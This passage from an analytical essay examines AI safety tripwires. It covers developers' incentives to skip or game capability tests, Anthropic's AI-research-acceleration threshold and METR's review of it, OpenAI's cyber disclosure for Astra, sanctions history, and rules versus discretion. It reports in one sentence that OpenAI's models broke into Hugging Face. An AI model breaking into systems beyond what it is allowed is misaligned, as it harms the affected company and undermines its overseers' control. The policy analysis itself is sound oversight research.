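The magnet effect may therefore depend on what the trigger does and how near the next one is. It may also depend on what the trigger measures. A separate model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts a weaker effect if a halt depends on how much prices are swinging rather than on how far they have fallen.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

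An AI developer is in much the same position as the fund managers who sold the wrong assets to keep a number above 30%. It usually knows more than anyone else about how close its model is to a threshold, has some influence over the measurement, and can choose not to measure at all.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will show its model has crossed a threshold, and that the resulting stop would cost it $500 million. The expected cost of testing is then $150 million, plus the cost of the test itself. An early warning would avoid expected harm worth $1 billion, but only a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer. The developer would therefore gain $100 million and lose $150 million in expectation, so it is better off not testing, even though testing would leave the world as a whole $850 million better off. If a milder response cost $200 million instead, the expected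 cost would drop to $60 million and the developer would want to test.

This assumes a developer may carry on with an untested model. If the developer has to stop unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, skipping the test costs the full $500 million, while running it costs $150 million on average. The harsh response then gives the developer a strong reason to test, but also a reason to choose a test its model will pass.

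No developer has published records showing how often it avoided a test for this reason. The closest available case is from 2026, when Anthropic approached a threshold and eventually said it had crossed it.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles. For the second test, the company must "observe or expect" the doubling, and automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. The rate to be doubled includes the fastest sustained progress the company made without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one, so if models used to improve ninefold a year by some measure, they would now have to improve 81-fold a year.

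In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report on this risk. METR thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but said it was less than a factor of two. METR also saw a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compared with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That indicator would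 have reached the threshold if its baseline had been only 1.5% lower.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. METR criticised how Anthropic presented an uncertain result, but did not accuse the company of hiding a disaster.

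Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had also changed the threshold since its previous assessment. Such a change may just correct a poor definition, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is approaching a threshold or moving it.

### How fast was Anthropic really going?

On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

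Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how much the estimated speed-up depends on the method. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that recent unreleased models had raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

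Staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because Anthropic's threshold measures the progress of the models and not the speed of the staff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how the two might fit together:

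1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, the other being more computing power. To double the total without speeding up the growth of computing power, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers' work is in turn only one of two inputs to better algorithms, since experiments also need computers. If both matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
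3. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace might now take a speed-up of around ten times.

Cotra stressed that the last figure is very uncertain. Still, a threshold of "twice as fast" would have been reached long ago if it were based on what researchers say about their own speed, and might not have been reached yet if it were based on the benchmark scores of all developers. A company that wanted to avoid a trigger could therefore choose a different defensible measure without falsifying anything.

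Outsiders can't check the choice, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help rivals go faster, which is plausible, since explaining a speed-up may help others copy it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capability research. This shows how far the company decides what others may measure, though it isn't evidence of avoiding a trigger, because no capability threshold depends on that division. METR also has an incentive problem, since it admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

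### Would a costlier response have delayed the admission?

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones.

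The admission did Anthropic little harm. It led to plans for better logs, ambitious security research and tests of the models' behaviour, and to outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic did not have to pause, because in February it had dropped its general commitment to do so. Its remaining duty to delay applies only if its competitors are either far behind or all careful.

A requirement to stop training would probably have made Anthropic's admission later or less likely, mainly because the company had a truthful way to avoid it. This is an inference, since nobody can test what Anthropic would have said in November under the old policy. By its own account, it had not based its decision on current models. If a pause had been at stake, its managers could have said that they had observed no doubling and that their forecasts were too uncertain to justify stopping.

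The pressure Karnofsky described under the old policy supports the inference, since the AI research threshold was one of the two sources of that pressure. But he said the pressure had not led to unreasonable calls, so it may not have changed the outcome. The August wording is weaker support. Anthropic chose the less alarming side of a very close estimate even though crossing the line would not have forced it to pause. But it also believed its estimate was probably too high, and secrecy about its research could explain why the public version said less.

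Other pressures would have pushed towards disclosure under either policy. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in a share offering risks being sued. Investors may have welcomed the news, since a company whose models speed up its own research looks like a good investment. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so there may have been little disagreement left to exploit. A burdensome response could have changed the timing of the company's answer more than the answer itself.

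### When a trigger makes people prepare

On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that developers will keep quiet about reaching a threshold if it triggers burdensome measures. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests, and acting on it meant slowing some of its most important work. A company trying to avoid its own threshold could easily have asked for another month of testing.

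The standard of proof probably made OpenAI more willing to disclose. It treated "cannot rule out" as enough to act, so further testing could clear the model but wasn't required before acting. OpenAI could also decide for itself how much work to pause, which let it limit the disruption. It made the announcement less than three weeks after discovering that its models had broken into Hugging Face, when a second unpleasant surprise would have been especially damaging. Announcing that a model may be dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model. One disclosure isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but it does show that a company may disclose reaching a known trigger even when the required response is disruptive.

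Supporters of triggers reply more broadly that people can avoid the consequences by doing what the rule is meant to encourage. Most prime funds had kept well over 30% of their assets liquid before March 2020, so the threshold may have encouraged caution for years before it encouraged a run. OpenAI says its framework had a similar effect in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. Before the models reached that level, the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

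Anthropic's filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons are a better-documented example. Karnofsky believes they became much harder to bypass than they would have been without something like the old policy. Researchers prioritised the filters largely because of the policy, and having a public goal also helped win cooperation from busy teams elsewhere in the company. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort, but thinks it proves that a policy can make a company do safety work it would otherwise neglect.

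The next set of protections had the opposite effect. They seemed to require defences against theft by governments, which he saw no plausible way to achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on unlikely solutions, or make small improvements and hope that the threshold stayed far away. He concluded that a demanding goal works best when people can reach it. He helped replace the old policy, so he had reason to stress its faults, but fund managers faced a similar problem in March 2020. They could add liquid assets in a calm year, but during the run they could maintain their level of liquid assets only by selling other assets.

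A single trigger can also lead a company both to prepare for the requirements and to weaken them. When Anthropic switched on its stricter protections in May 2025, it had the new filters ready and did not need to delay the model. That same month, it made the matching security standard easier to meet.

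## What have automatic sanctions done to the goals they served?

Governments wrote automatic responses into law long before AI developers wrote them into policies, and some of those laws were stricter. Under every AI framework described so far, someone has to judge whether a model as a whole has crossed a danger threshold, but some sanctions laws left officials almost nothing to judge because they were triggered by events that are hard to dispute, such as a nuclear test or a United Nations vote. Most of these sanctions are old enough for us to know what followed, though it is harder to tell what they caused.

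### The Pressler Amendment

In 1985 Congress banned most economic and military aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). The law, named after Senator Larry Pressler, was meant to give Pakistan a reason to stop short of building a bomb.

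The cutoff would take effect unless the president signed a certification. OpenAI's 30-minute rule likewise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to prevent the automatic response. But presidents kept signing until 1990 because they needed Pakistan's help in the secret war against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. They had known for years that Pakistan's nuclear program was making progress. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes how US intelligence detected an increase in covert purchases of nuclear technology in 1982. Some officials later said that when the government certified Pakistan in 1989, it knew that Pakistan had probably crossed limits drawn by earlier administrations. This looks like a case where a threshold was crossed and the automatic response didn't follow. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic to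 find that a threshold had not been reached, but the officials in Washington seem to have given in to it.

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, and in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not certify. The resulting cutoff ended all military sales between the United States and Pakistan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). It also blocked the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters. A senator complained in the Congressional Record (1995) that Pakistan had paid about $650 million for 17 of them. Five years after the cutoff, Pakistan had received neither the planes nor a refund.

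The damage to military contacts is the easiest effect to attribute to the sanctions, because the law directly required much of it. Pakistani officers largely stopped attending American military schools for about a decade. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, said in 2010 that cutting these ties had been a grave mistake.

The effect on the nuclear programme is much less clear. Pakistan tested six weapons in May 1998, so the cutoff didn't stop the programme. But Pakistan had started it in the 1970s, continued it while receiving generous aid, and tested only after India did. Pressler himself wrote, in a book extract published by Penguin, that his policy "had the opposite effect on Pakistan". But he was complaining mainly about the years before the cutoff, when Pakistan took the aid and ignored the conditions, and President Reagan failed to enforce them. The cutoff may even have limited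 Pakistan's nuclear forces slightly by withholding F-16s, which can carry nuclear bombs.

The 1990 penalty left the United States with less to threaten Pakistan with. When President Bill Clinton tried to talk Pakistan out of testing a nuclear weapon in May 1998, Pakistan had already lost most of its American aid, and part of what he could offer was relief from that penalty.

### The Glenn Amendment

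The Glenn Amendment left less room for judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, this part of the Arms Export Control Act, in its 1994 form, requires economic and military sanctions on countries that engage in certain kinds of nuclear proliferation. The amendment was meant to deter tests by making punishment certain. The president could briefly delay the sanctions but not waive them.

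The certainty of sanctions did not deter India or Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. India tested on 11 May, and Clinton imposed the sanctions two days later. Pakistan saw this happen and still tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton sanctioned it on that last day.

Congress began to undo the law within weeks. On 14 July, 45 days after the sanctions on Pakistan began, Clinton signed an exemption for farm exports financed by the US Department of Agriculture. The Congressional Research Service notes that this let American wheat farmers take part in auctions where Pakistan was a major buyer. The same act exempted government financing for medicine and private loans for fertiliser exports. In October, Congress let the president waive many of the remaining economic sanctions for a year, including those on foreign aid, commercial bank lending and American support for international loans.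 On 7 November, Clinton announced that he would use this power. Congress later made the waiver authority permanent, and President George W. Bush used it to lift the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries in September 2001, days after the 11 September attacks. Afghanistan was part of the reason for resuming American aid to Pakistan, as it had been for continuing that aid in the 1980s.

Wheat farmers got the first exemption for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons. They were about to lose sales, could say when, and had representatives in Congress. The House committee that asked for a proper study of the economic effects got one only after most of the relief was in place. The investigation for the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* began in April 1999, nine months after the wheat exemption.

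India and Pakistan kept their weapons, though each announced a moratorium on further testing within weeks of its own tests. The White House justified easing the sanctions by citing positive steps both countries had taken (*Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, 1998). The sanctions and the prospect of relief may both have encouraged those steps. But the two countries may have stopped testing simply because they had learned what they needed.

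### UNESCO

UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. Two American laws from the 1990s prohibit US funding for UN bodies that admit the Palestine Liberation Organization, or that admit as a state any group that lacks the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. Congress passed them to discourage UN bodies from recognising a Palestinian state before a peace agreement with Israel.

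UNESCO's members voted to admit Palestine on 31 October 2011, despite an American warning. The United States cut off its funding the same day and withheld a $60 million payment due in November (Klapper, 2011, *US cuts funding for UNESCO after Palestinian vote*). The Obama administration asked Congress for the power to waive the laws that required the cutoff, but Congress did not grant it.

The cutoff then triggered a second automatic rule. A country that pays UNESCO nothing for two years loses its vote, so in November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference, where all members meet. UNESCO's director-general, Irina Bokova, told reporters that this wasn't a punishment but "just our rules", according to Newser. The agency lost about $80 million a year, a fifth of its budget. Bokova had warned in 2011 that the cutoff would weaken UNESCO's ability to build free and open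 societies, as Common Dreams (2011) reported.

The cause is clearer here than in any other case in this section, because both losses followed directly from written rules and there was no war or test by a rival to account for them. The losses also hurt the goal behind the American laws. The United States had been voting against resolutions that it thought singled out Israel unfairly, but after 2013 it could no longer do so in the General Conference, while Palestine remained a member.

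The laws may have worked better elsewhere. Palestine did not go on to become a full member of the World Health Organization, which also relied heavily on American money. What happened to UNESCO may have deterred both Palestine and the WHO, but Palestine also had other diplomatic reasons to hold back.

Congress passed a waiver for UNESCO in December 2022, more than eleven years after the cutoff. By then the United States had left the agency. It rejoined in 2023, and in 2025 it announced that it would leave again. Wheat farmers had waited only 45 days for relief, whereas few American voters lost income from the UNESCO cutoff, which suggests that the speed of relief depends on who bears the cost.

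### Iran and the return of UN sanctions

The UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025 were automatic only once a country had chosen to start the process. A 2015 Security Council resolution had lifted them as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. If any country still in the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any one permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, after offering to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. The sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China dispute that they legally apply.

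One goal was therefore to restore inspections, which had stopped well before the sanctions returned. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, describes the events in its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It stopped all inspections in Iran on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

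| Period | Event at the start | Inspections at bombed sites | Inspections at undamaged sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | | Regular | Regular |
| 13 June to 27 September 2025 | Israeli strikes, soon joined by the United States | None | Bushehr power plant, from late August |
| 28 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 | UN sanctions return | None | Bushehr and other facilities, including four in Tehran |
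| From 28 February 2026 | Second war | None | Almost none outside Bushehr |

The bombed sites had already been closed to inspectors for 15 weeks when the sanctions returned, so the sanctions can't have closed them. Access to undamaged sites improved that autumn. On 19 November, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that inspectors had visited many of them (IAEA, 2025).

The sanctions may have ended an inspection agreement that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed in Cairo on 9 September. It covered all declared sites and required Iran to report on the bombed ones. Iran warned that it would abandon the agreement if the sanctions came back, and on 20 October the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council said it had done so, according to JNS. But Iran formally notified the IAEA that the agreement was over only after the agency's board passed a critical resolution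 on 20 November, and its foreign minister then blamed the resolution (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

Nobody knows whether Iran would have kept the agreement if the sanctions had not returned. The day after the signing, the IAEA began giving two weeks' notice of visits to undamaged sites in Tehran and Isfahan. At first Iran allowed only the visits to one research reactor. It may never have intended to comply, or it may have refused the other visits in reaction to the sanctions, which were about to return when the visits fell due.

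The second war did more obvious damage. Grossi said in September 2026 that inspectors had been almost entirely shut out for six months (Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026)). In June he had still been confident that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026)). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that September, for the first time in 20 years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described this as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

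*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. They would normally check Iran's most highly enriched uranium every month, but have been unable to do so since June 2025. The IAEA estimates this stock at 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further.

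Iran mainly blames the attacks for the loss of inspections. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its foreign ministry spokesman called "military aggression" the principal cause in Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Iran has an interest in blaming its attackers, but it would have an equal interest in blaming the sanctions if it wanted them lifted, and it doesn't blame them in either account. The strikes and the second war therefore explain most of the loss, and the sanctions at most some of it.

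An earlier decision offers better evidence that sanctions can lead to reduced inspections. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and reimposed its own sanctions, even though the evidence showed that Iran was complying, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller pointed out in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Iran's parliament later ordered an end to some inspection rights unless sanctions were lifted, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. But President Trump chose to reimpose those sanctions, so the case doesn't show what automatic triggers do.

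### The case for the threat

Judging these laws by the sanctions that governments imposed may be a mistake, because when the threat of sanctions works, there is no sanction to study. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme, so those with most to lose never start one. The leaders who go ahead care least about American sanctions, and imposing sanctions on them usually fails.

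Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can give a misleading picture of how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb. Fourteen depend on the United States and drop the idea. The other six start programmes, and sanctions stop one. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions finds a success rate of one in six, although 15 of the 20 governments have ended up without a bomb. The threat of sanctions may have deterred all 14, or only four if the other ten would have dropped the idea anyway, for instance because of the expense. The researcher can't tell which from the imposed sanctions, because they are the same in both cases.

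To avoid this problem, a researcher has to include countries that never started a nuclear weapons programme. Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, built a dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress wrote them into law and the United States began to use them regularly. Miller found that from then on sanctions failed to halt programmes already under way, but deterred countries that relied on the United States for trade or security from starting new ones. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

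Several reviewers of Miller's later book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, found the evidence for sanctions convincing. But Julia Macdonald noted that supplier countries had also begun restricting sales of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of American policy. Andrew Coe argued that the book neglected the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to keep its allies from getting the bomb. Fear of damaging their ties with Washington led South Korea and Taiwan to give up programmes they had already begun, which partly answers Macdonald's objection. Even in those two countries, some of the credit may belong to American officials who applied pressure case by case, rather than to laws that made sanctions automatic.

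Miller's account fits the four cases fairly well. India did not depend much on the United States. Pakistan did in the 1980s, but it had little reason to believe the threat. A nuclear historian wrote in Dawn (2017) that Pakistan had agreed to the Pressler Amendment as the only way to keep its aid, on the clear understanding that the certifications would continue as long as the aid package did. The UNESCO law threatened the agency, but its members could vote for Palestine without bearing the financial loss themselves. Miller has also argued that threats work only if a country can avoid sanctions by showing restraint, and after 2018 Iran had reason to doubt that it could.

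The evidence doesn't show whether the quick waivers of 1998 weakened later threats. Miller's sample ends only two years afterwards, and few countries have started programmes since.

### What carries over to AI

The selection problem applies to AI tripwires too. The pauses and cutoffs of 2026 are easy to find because something had gone wrong or somebody feared that it had. Cases where a developer strengthened its protections early to avoid a pause are much harder to find, as with the filters that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's old policy. Counting only the pauses would make tripwires look worse than they are.

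But some harm is equally hard to see. If a developer puts off a test to avoid a trigger, there is no pause to count. Similarly, investors fled prime funds before any fund had blocked withdrawals, so there was no blocked withdrawal to count. Separating hidden successes from hidden failures would take something like Miller's sample, with many developers, only some of them facing a credible trigger. But there are only a handful of leading developers, and most adopted similar policies within about two years of each other.

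The test introduced earlier, *p* × *B* > *H*, also starts too late to capture this, because it compares risks once a tripwire has gone off. If having the rule lowers the risk by *D* beforehand, and the tripwire goes off with probability *q*, then the rule lowers risk overall if

*D* + *q* × (*p* × *B* − *H*) > 0.

Suppose a response adds 2 in 1,000 to the risk on average and has a 25% chance of happening. The rule is still worth having if it lowers the risk by more than 0.5 in 1,000 before any response happens. But *D* can be negative if developers avoid tests, and then even a response that works well may not make up for it.

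Nuclear inspectors needed Iran's consent to work there, and AI testers such as AISI often need a developer's consent to test its models. If a British law blocked a company's models whenever AISI reported a certain result, the company might stop sharing them before release, and AISI would lose the access its reports depend on. A legal duty to allow testing would reduce this risk, though Iran had a legal duty to allow inspections and shut inspectors out anyway.

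A developer that pauses its own model faces less of this danger, because no second party can retaliate. OpenAI's staff controlled both Astra and the tests on it, so any testing that stopped in August did so because they had made the pause broad enough to cover it. They could restart that testing without negotiating with anyone.

The history of the Glenn Amendment suggests a different risk for developers, that the first exemptions may go to whoever can show losses soonest. The June export order offers some support for this, since selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign defenders did. Inside a company, a product team can name the customers it is losing, while a team studying deception can show only that a result is late. But OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first in August, so a company can choose a better order if its managers want to.

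Deterrence carries over least well from nuclear sanctions to AI thresholds. A government chooses whether to test a bomb and can usually be sure it hasn't tested one by accident. But a developer may not learn that its model is near a threshold until it gets the test results, as happened with Astra. It can avoid crossing the threshold by training less capable models, but it is trying to build more capable ones.

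A pause can also be useful without changing anyone's mind. Sanctions on Pakistan left its weapons in place and could succeed only if its leaders decided to give them up. When OpenAI locks a model's weights away, the model can't attack anyone, whatever its developers or rivals think of the pause. The poor record of imposed sanctions is therefore weak evidence against pauses. It is more relevant to cutoffs that one government imposes on another country's users, who can keep working with a different model.

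Miller's point about restraint matters for governments that want developers to invest in protections. The June order applied to Fable 5 even though CAISI reportedly rated Anthropic's filters highly. If developers come to expect a cutoff however well they protect a model, the threat of one gives them less reason to invest in protecting it.

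## When is a fixed rule better than a decision made at the time?

Congress wanted the penalty for a nuclear test to be certain, but it began making exceptions to the Glenn Amendment within weeks of Pakistan's tests. Each exception may have been sensible once the tests had happened. But a government that expects exceptions has less to fear when it is deciding whether to test. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce in advance differs from the one that looks best when the time comes. It is the main theoretical argument for fixed rules, and it applies to an AI developer that promises to pause.

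### Why a good plan can look wrong later

Fischer (1988) explains that until 1977, theory seemed to show that discretion was at least as good as any rule. Officials with discretion could choose whatever policy a good rule prescribed, and could also depart from it when they needed to.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that discretion can do worse than a fixed rule even when officials are well informed and want what the public wants. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But once houses exist, protecting them is worth the money. People expect a government that always does what is best at the time to protect the houses, so they build there.

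Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment *u* falls below its natural rate *u*\* only if inflation *x* is higher than the rate people expected, *xᵉ*:

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*xᵉ* − *x*).

To keep the algebra simple, suppose that officials want to make *u* + *ax*²/2 as small as possible. Taking expectations as given, they choose an inflation rate of *x* = λ/*a*. But the public can do the same calculation and expects that rate, so unemployment stays at *u*\*. A rule that fixed inflation at zero would give the same unemployment with stable prices.

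A rule has this advantage only if people's expectations about later policy affect what they do now, and only if what they do now matters. For example, a flood plain where nobody wants to live doesn't need a rule.

### What happens to a promise to pause

When a developer promises to pause, its own staff are the people most likely to react. If they expect a pause unless the protections are ready, they have a reason to finish the protections early. Karnofsky saw this effect with Anthropic's filters.

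Suppose a pause would cost $100 million, counting everybody's losses, while carrying on without the protections would do $60 million of expected harm. If the protections aren't ready when the model crosses the threshold, carrying on is better overall. But suppose staff have an 80% chance of finishing in time if they are sure that missing the deadline would trigger a pause, and a 40% chance if they are sure it wouldn't. The expected cost of committing to a pause is then 20% of $100 million, or $20 million. The expected cost of deciding at the time, which would mean carrying on, is 60% of $60 million, or $36 million. Committing in advance is therefore better, even though pausing will look like a mistake whenever the company has to do it.

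If the staff don't believe the promise and the company keeps it anyway, the expected cost is $60 million, the worst result of all.

Most promises fall somewhere between certain and worthless. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a policymaker who breaks its plan with a fixed probability that the public knows. The same idea works here. Let *c* be the chance that the company keeps its promise, and suppose that the chance of finishing in time rises steadily with *c*. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

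(0.6 − 0.4*c*) × (60 + 40*c*) = 36 − 16*c*².

If the company is 50% likely to keep its promise, the promise saves $4 million, only a quarter of the $16 million it would save if the company were certain to keep it.

In practice a developer is even more tempted to break its promise, because other people would suffer much of the harm from carrying on.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure from them, and hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. Frontier safety frameworks have no similar protection, because even under California's SB 53 a developer can rewrite its framework at any time.

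### When the facts change after the rule is written

A two-year delay would make a developer's promise more believable, but it would also hold the developer to old rules in a field that changes quickly. When Anthropic replaced its first policy, it recalled that language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote that policy in September 2023. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI had a similar problem that summer, when it began rewriting a framework that it admitted was outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

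In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content officials work out before people act, such as a speed limit. They work out the content of a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, only afterwards. A rule takes more effort to write than a standard but less to apply, because with a standard somebody has to decide what the law requires in each case. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often.

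Suppose writing a rule takes 1,000 hours of expert time and applying it takes 20 hours per case, while deciding a case without one takes 200. The rule saves time from the sixth case onwards. A company that handles alerts from its monitoring system every day will soon reach six cases, so it makes sense for OpenAI to have a fixed procedure for serious alerts. But it may face a Critical threshold only once or twice before it rewrites the definition, which is too few times for a rule to save time.

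The time available to decide also matters. If an agent is already attacking another company's computers, nobody has 200 hours to think about how to respond, so a rule may be worth writing in advance even if the event never happens.

Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are simple and standards are complicated. A rule can contain exceptions. If a developer writes down in advance that a pause doesn't cover alignment experiments in a secure environment, it is still following a fixed rule, and nobody has to argue for the exception during the crisis. Some of the harm that critics blame on rules being fixed comes from the rules being too simple.

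Economists have found similar limits to the case for rules in monetary policy. Orphanides (1999) modelled a central bank that faces the problem Kydland and Prescott described but also benefits from flexibility, and found that adopting a rule was best only under certain conditions.

### Rules that can be overridden at a cost

The economist Susanne Lohmann published a model in 1992 that combines a rule with some discretion. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This banker keeps inflation low but does too little to help in a severe recession. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, although using it would do the government some harm. After a small shock, that harm would outweigh the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. After an extreme shock, the banker knows that the government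 would gain from the dismissal, and gives way.

A developer could treat a pause in the same way. Call the cost of overriding the rule *k*. Managers will carry on despite the rule only if

cost of pausing − harm from carrying on > *k*.

In the earlier example, the difference is $40 million. If *k* is $50 million, the company pauses, and its staff have a reason to prepare. But if the pause would also shut down the monitoring of other models, bringing its total cost to $300 million, the difference is $240 million and the managers override the rule. When *k* is zero, the managers have complete discretion.

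Choosing the right *k* is hard. If it is too low, staff will expect an override and stop preparing, which makes an override more likely. Economists who studied fixed exchange rates found that expectations can be self-fulfilling in this way even if *k* is set correctly.

Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause of this kind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it changed between versions. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

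Anthropic changed the policy instead of using the clause. An escape clause can't make a promise harder to abandon than the easiest way out allows, and for a company that controls its own policy, the easiest way out may be to amend it. Anthropic's present policy makes overrides slightly harder by requiring extra approvals when managers rely heavily on rivals' risks, but Anthropic can amend that requirement too.

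### A break-even point

A simple model can show how good a company's judgement must be for discretion to work better than a fixed rule. The model covers only what happens after a tripwire has gone off.

In a share *q* of cases, the response backfires and does a net loss of *h*, for example because it stops important safety work. A fixed rule always triggers the response, so its average loss is *qh*. Managers with discretion spot these cases and avoid the loss. But in the remaining cases, where the response is right, they wrongly carry on in a share *d*, each time with a loss of *L*. Their average loss is (1 − *q*)*dL*, so the rule does better when

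(1 − *q*)*dL* > *qh*.

If *q* is 0.2 and both losses are 10, the average loss is 2 under the rule and 8*d* under discretion. These are equal when *d* is 0.25, so a company whose managers carry on in more than a quarter of the cases where they should stop would do better with the rule.

The table gives the break-even value of *d* for other assumptions. The rule does better if managers make the mistake more often than this.

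| Share of cases where the response backfires | *L* is half of *h* | *L* equals *h* | *L* is four times *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 11% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 30% | 86% | 43% | 11% |
| 50% | Rule never better | Rule never better | 25% |

The last column matters most for catastrophic risks, where wrongly carrying on could be far worse than an unnecessary delay. Even if half of all responses backfired, a rule would be better than managers who were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

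In the model, managers spot every case in which the response would backfire, which makes discretion look better than it is. If they spot only 60% of these cases, the break-even point in the main example falls from 25% to 15%.

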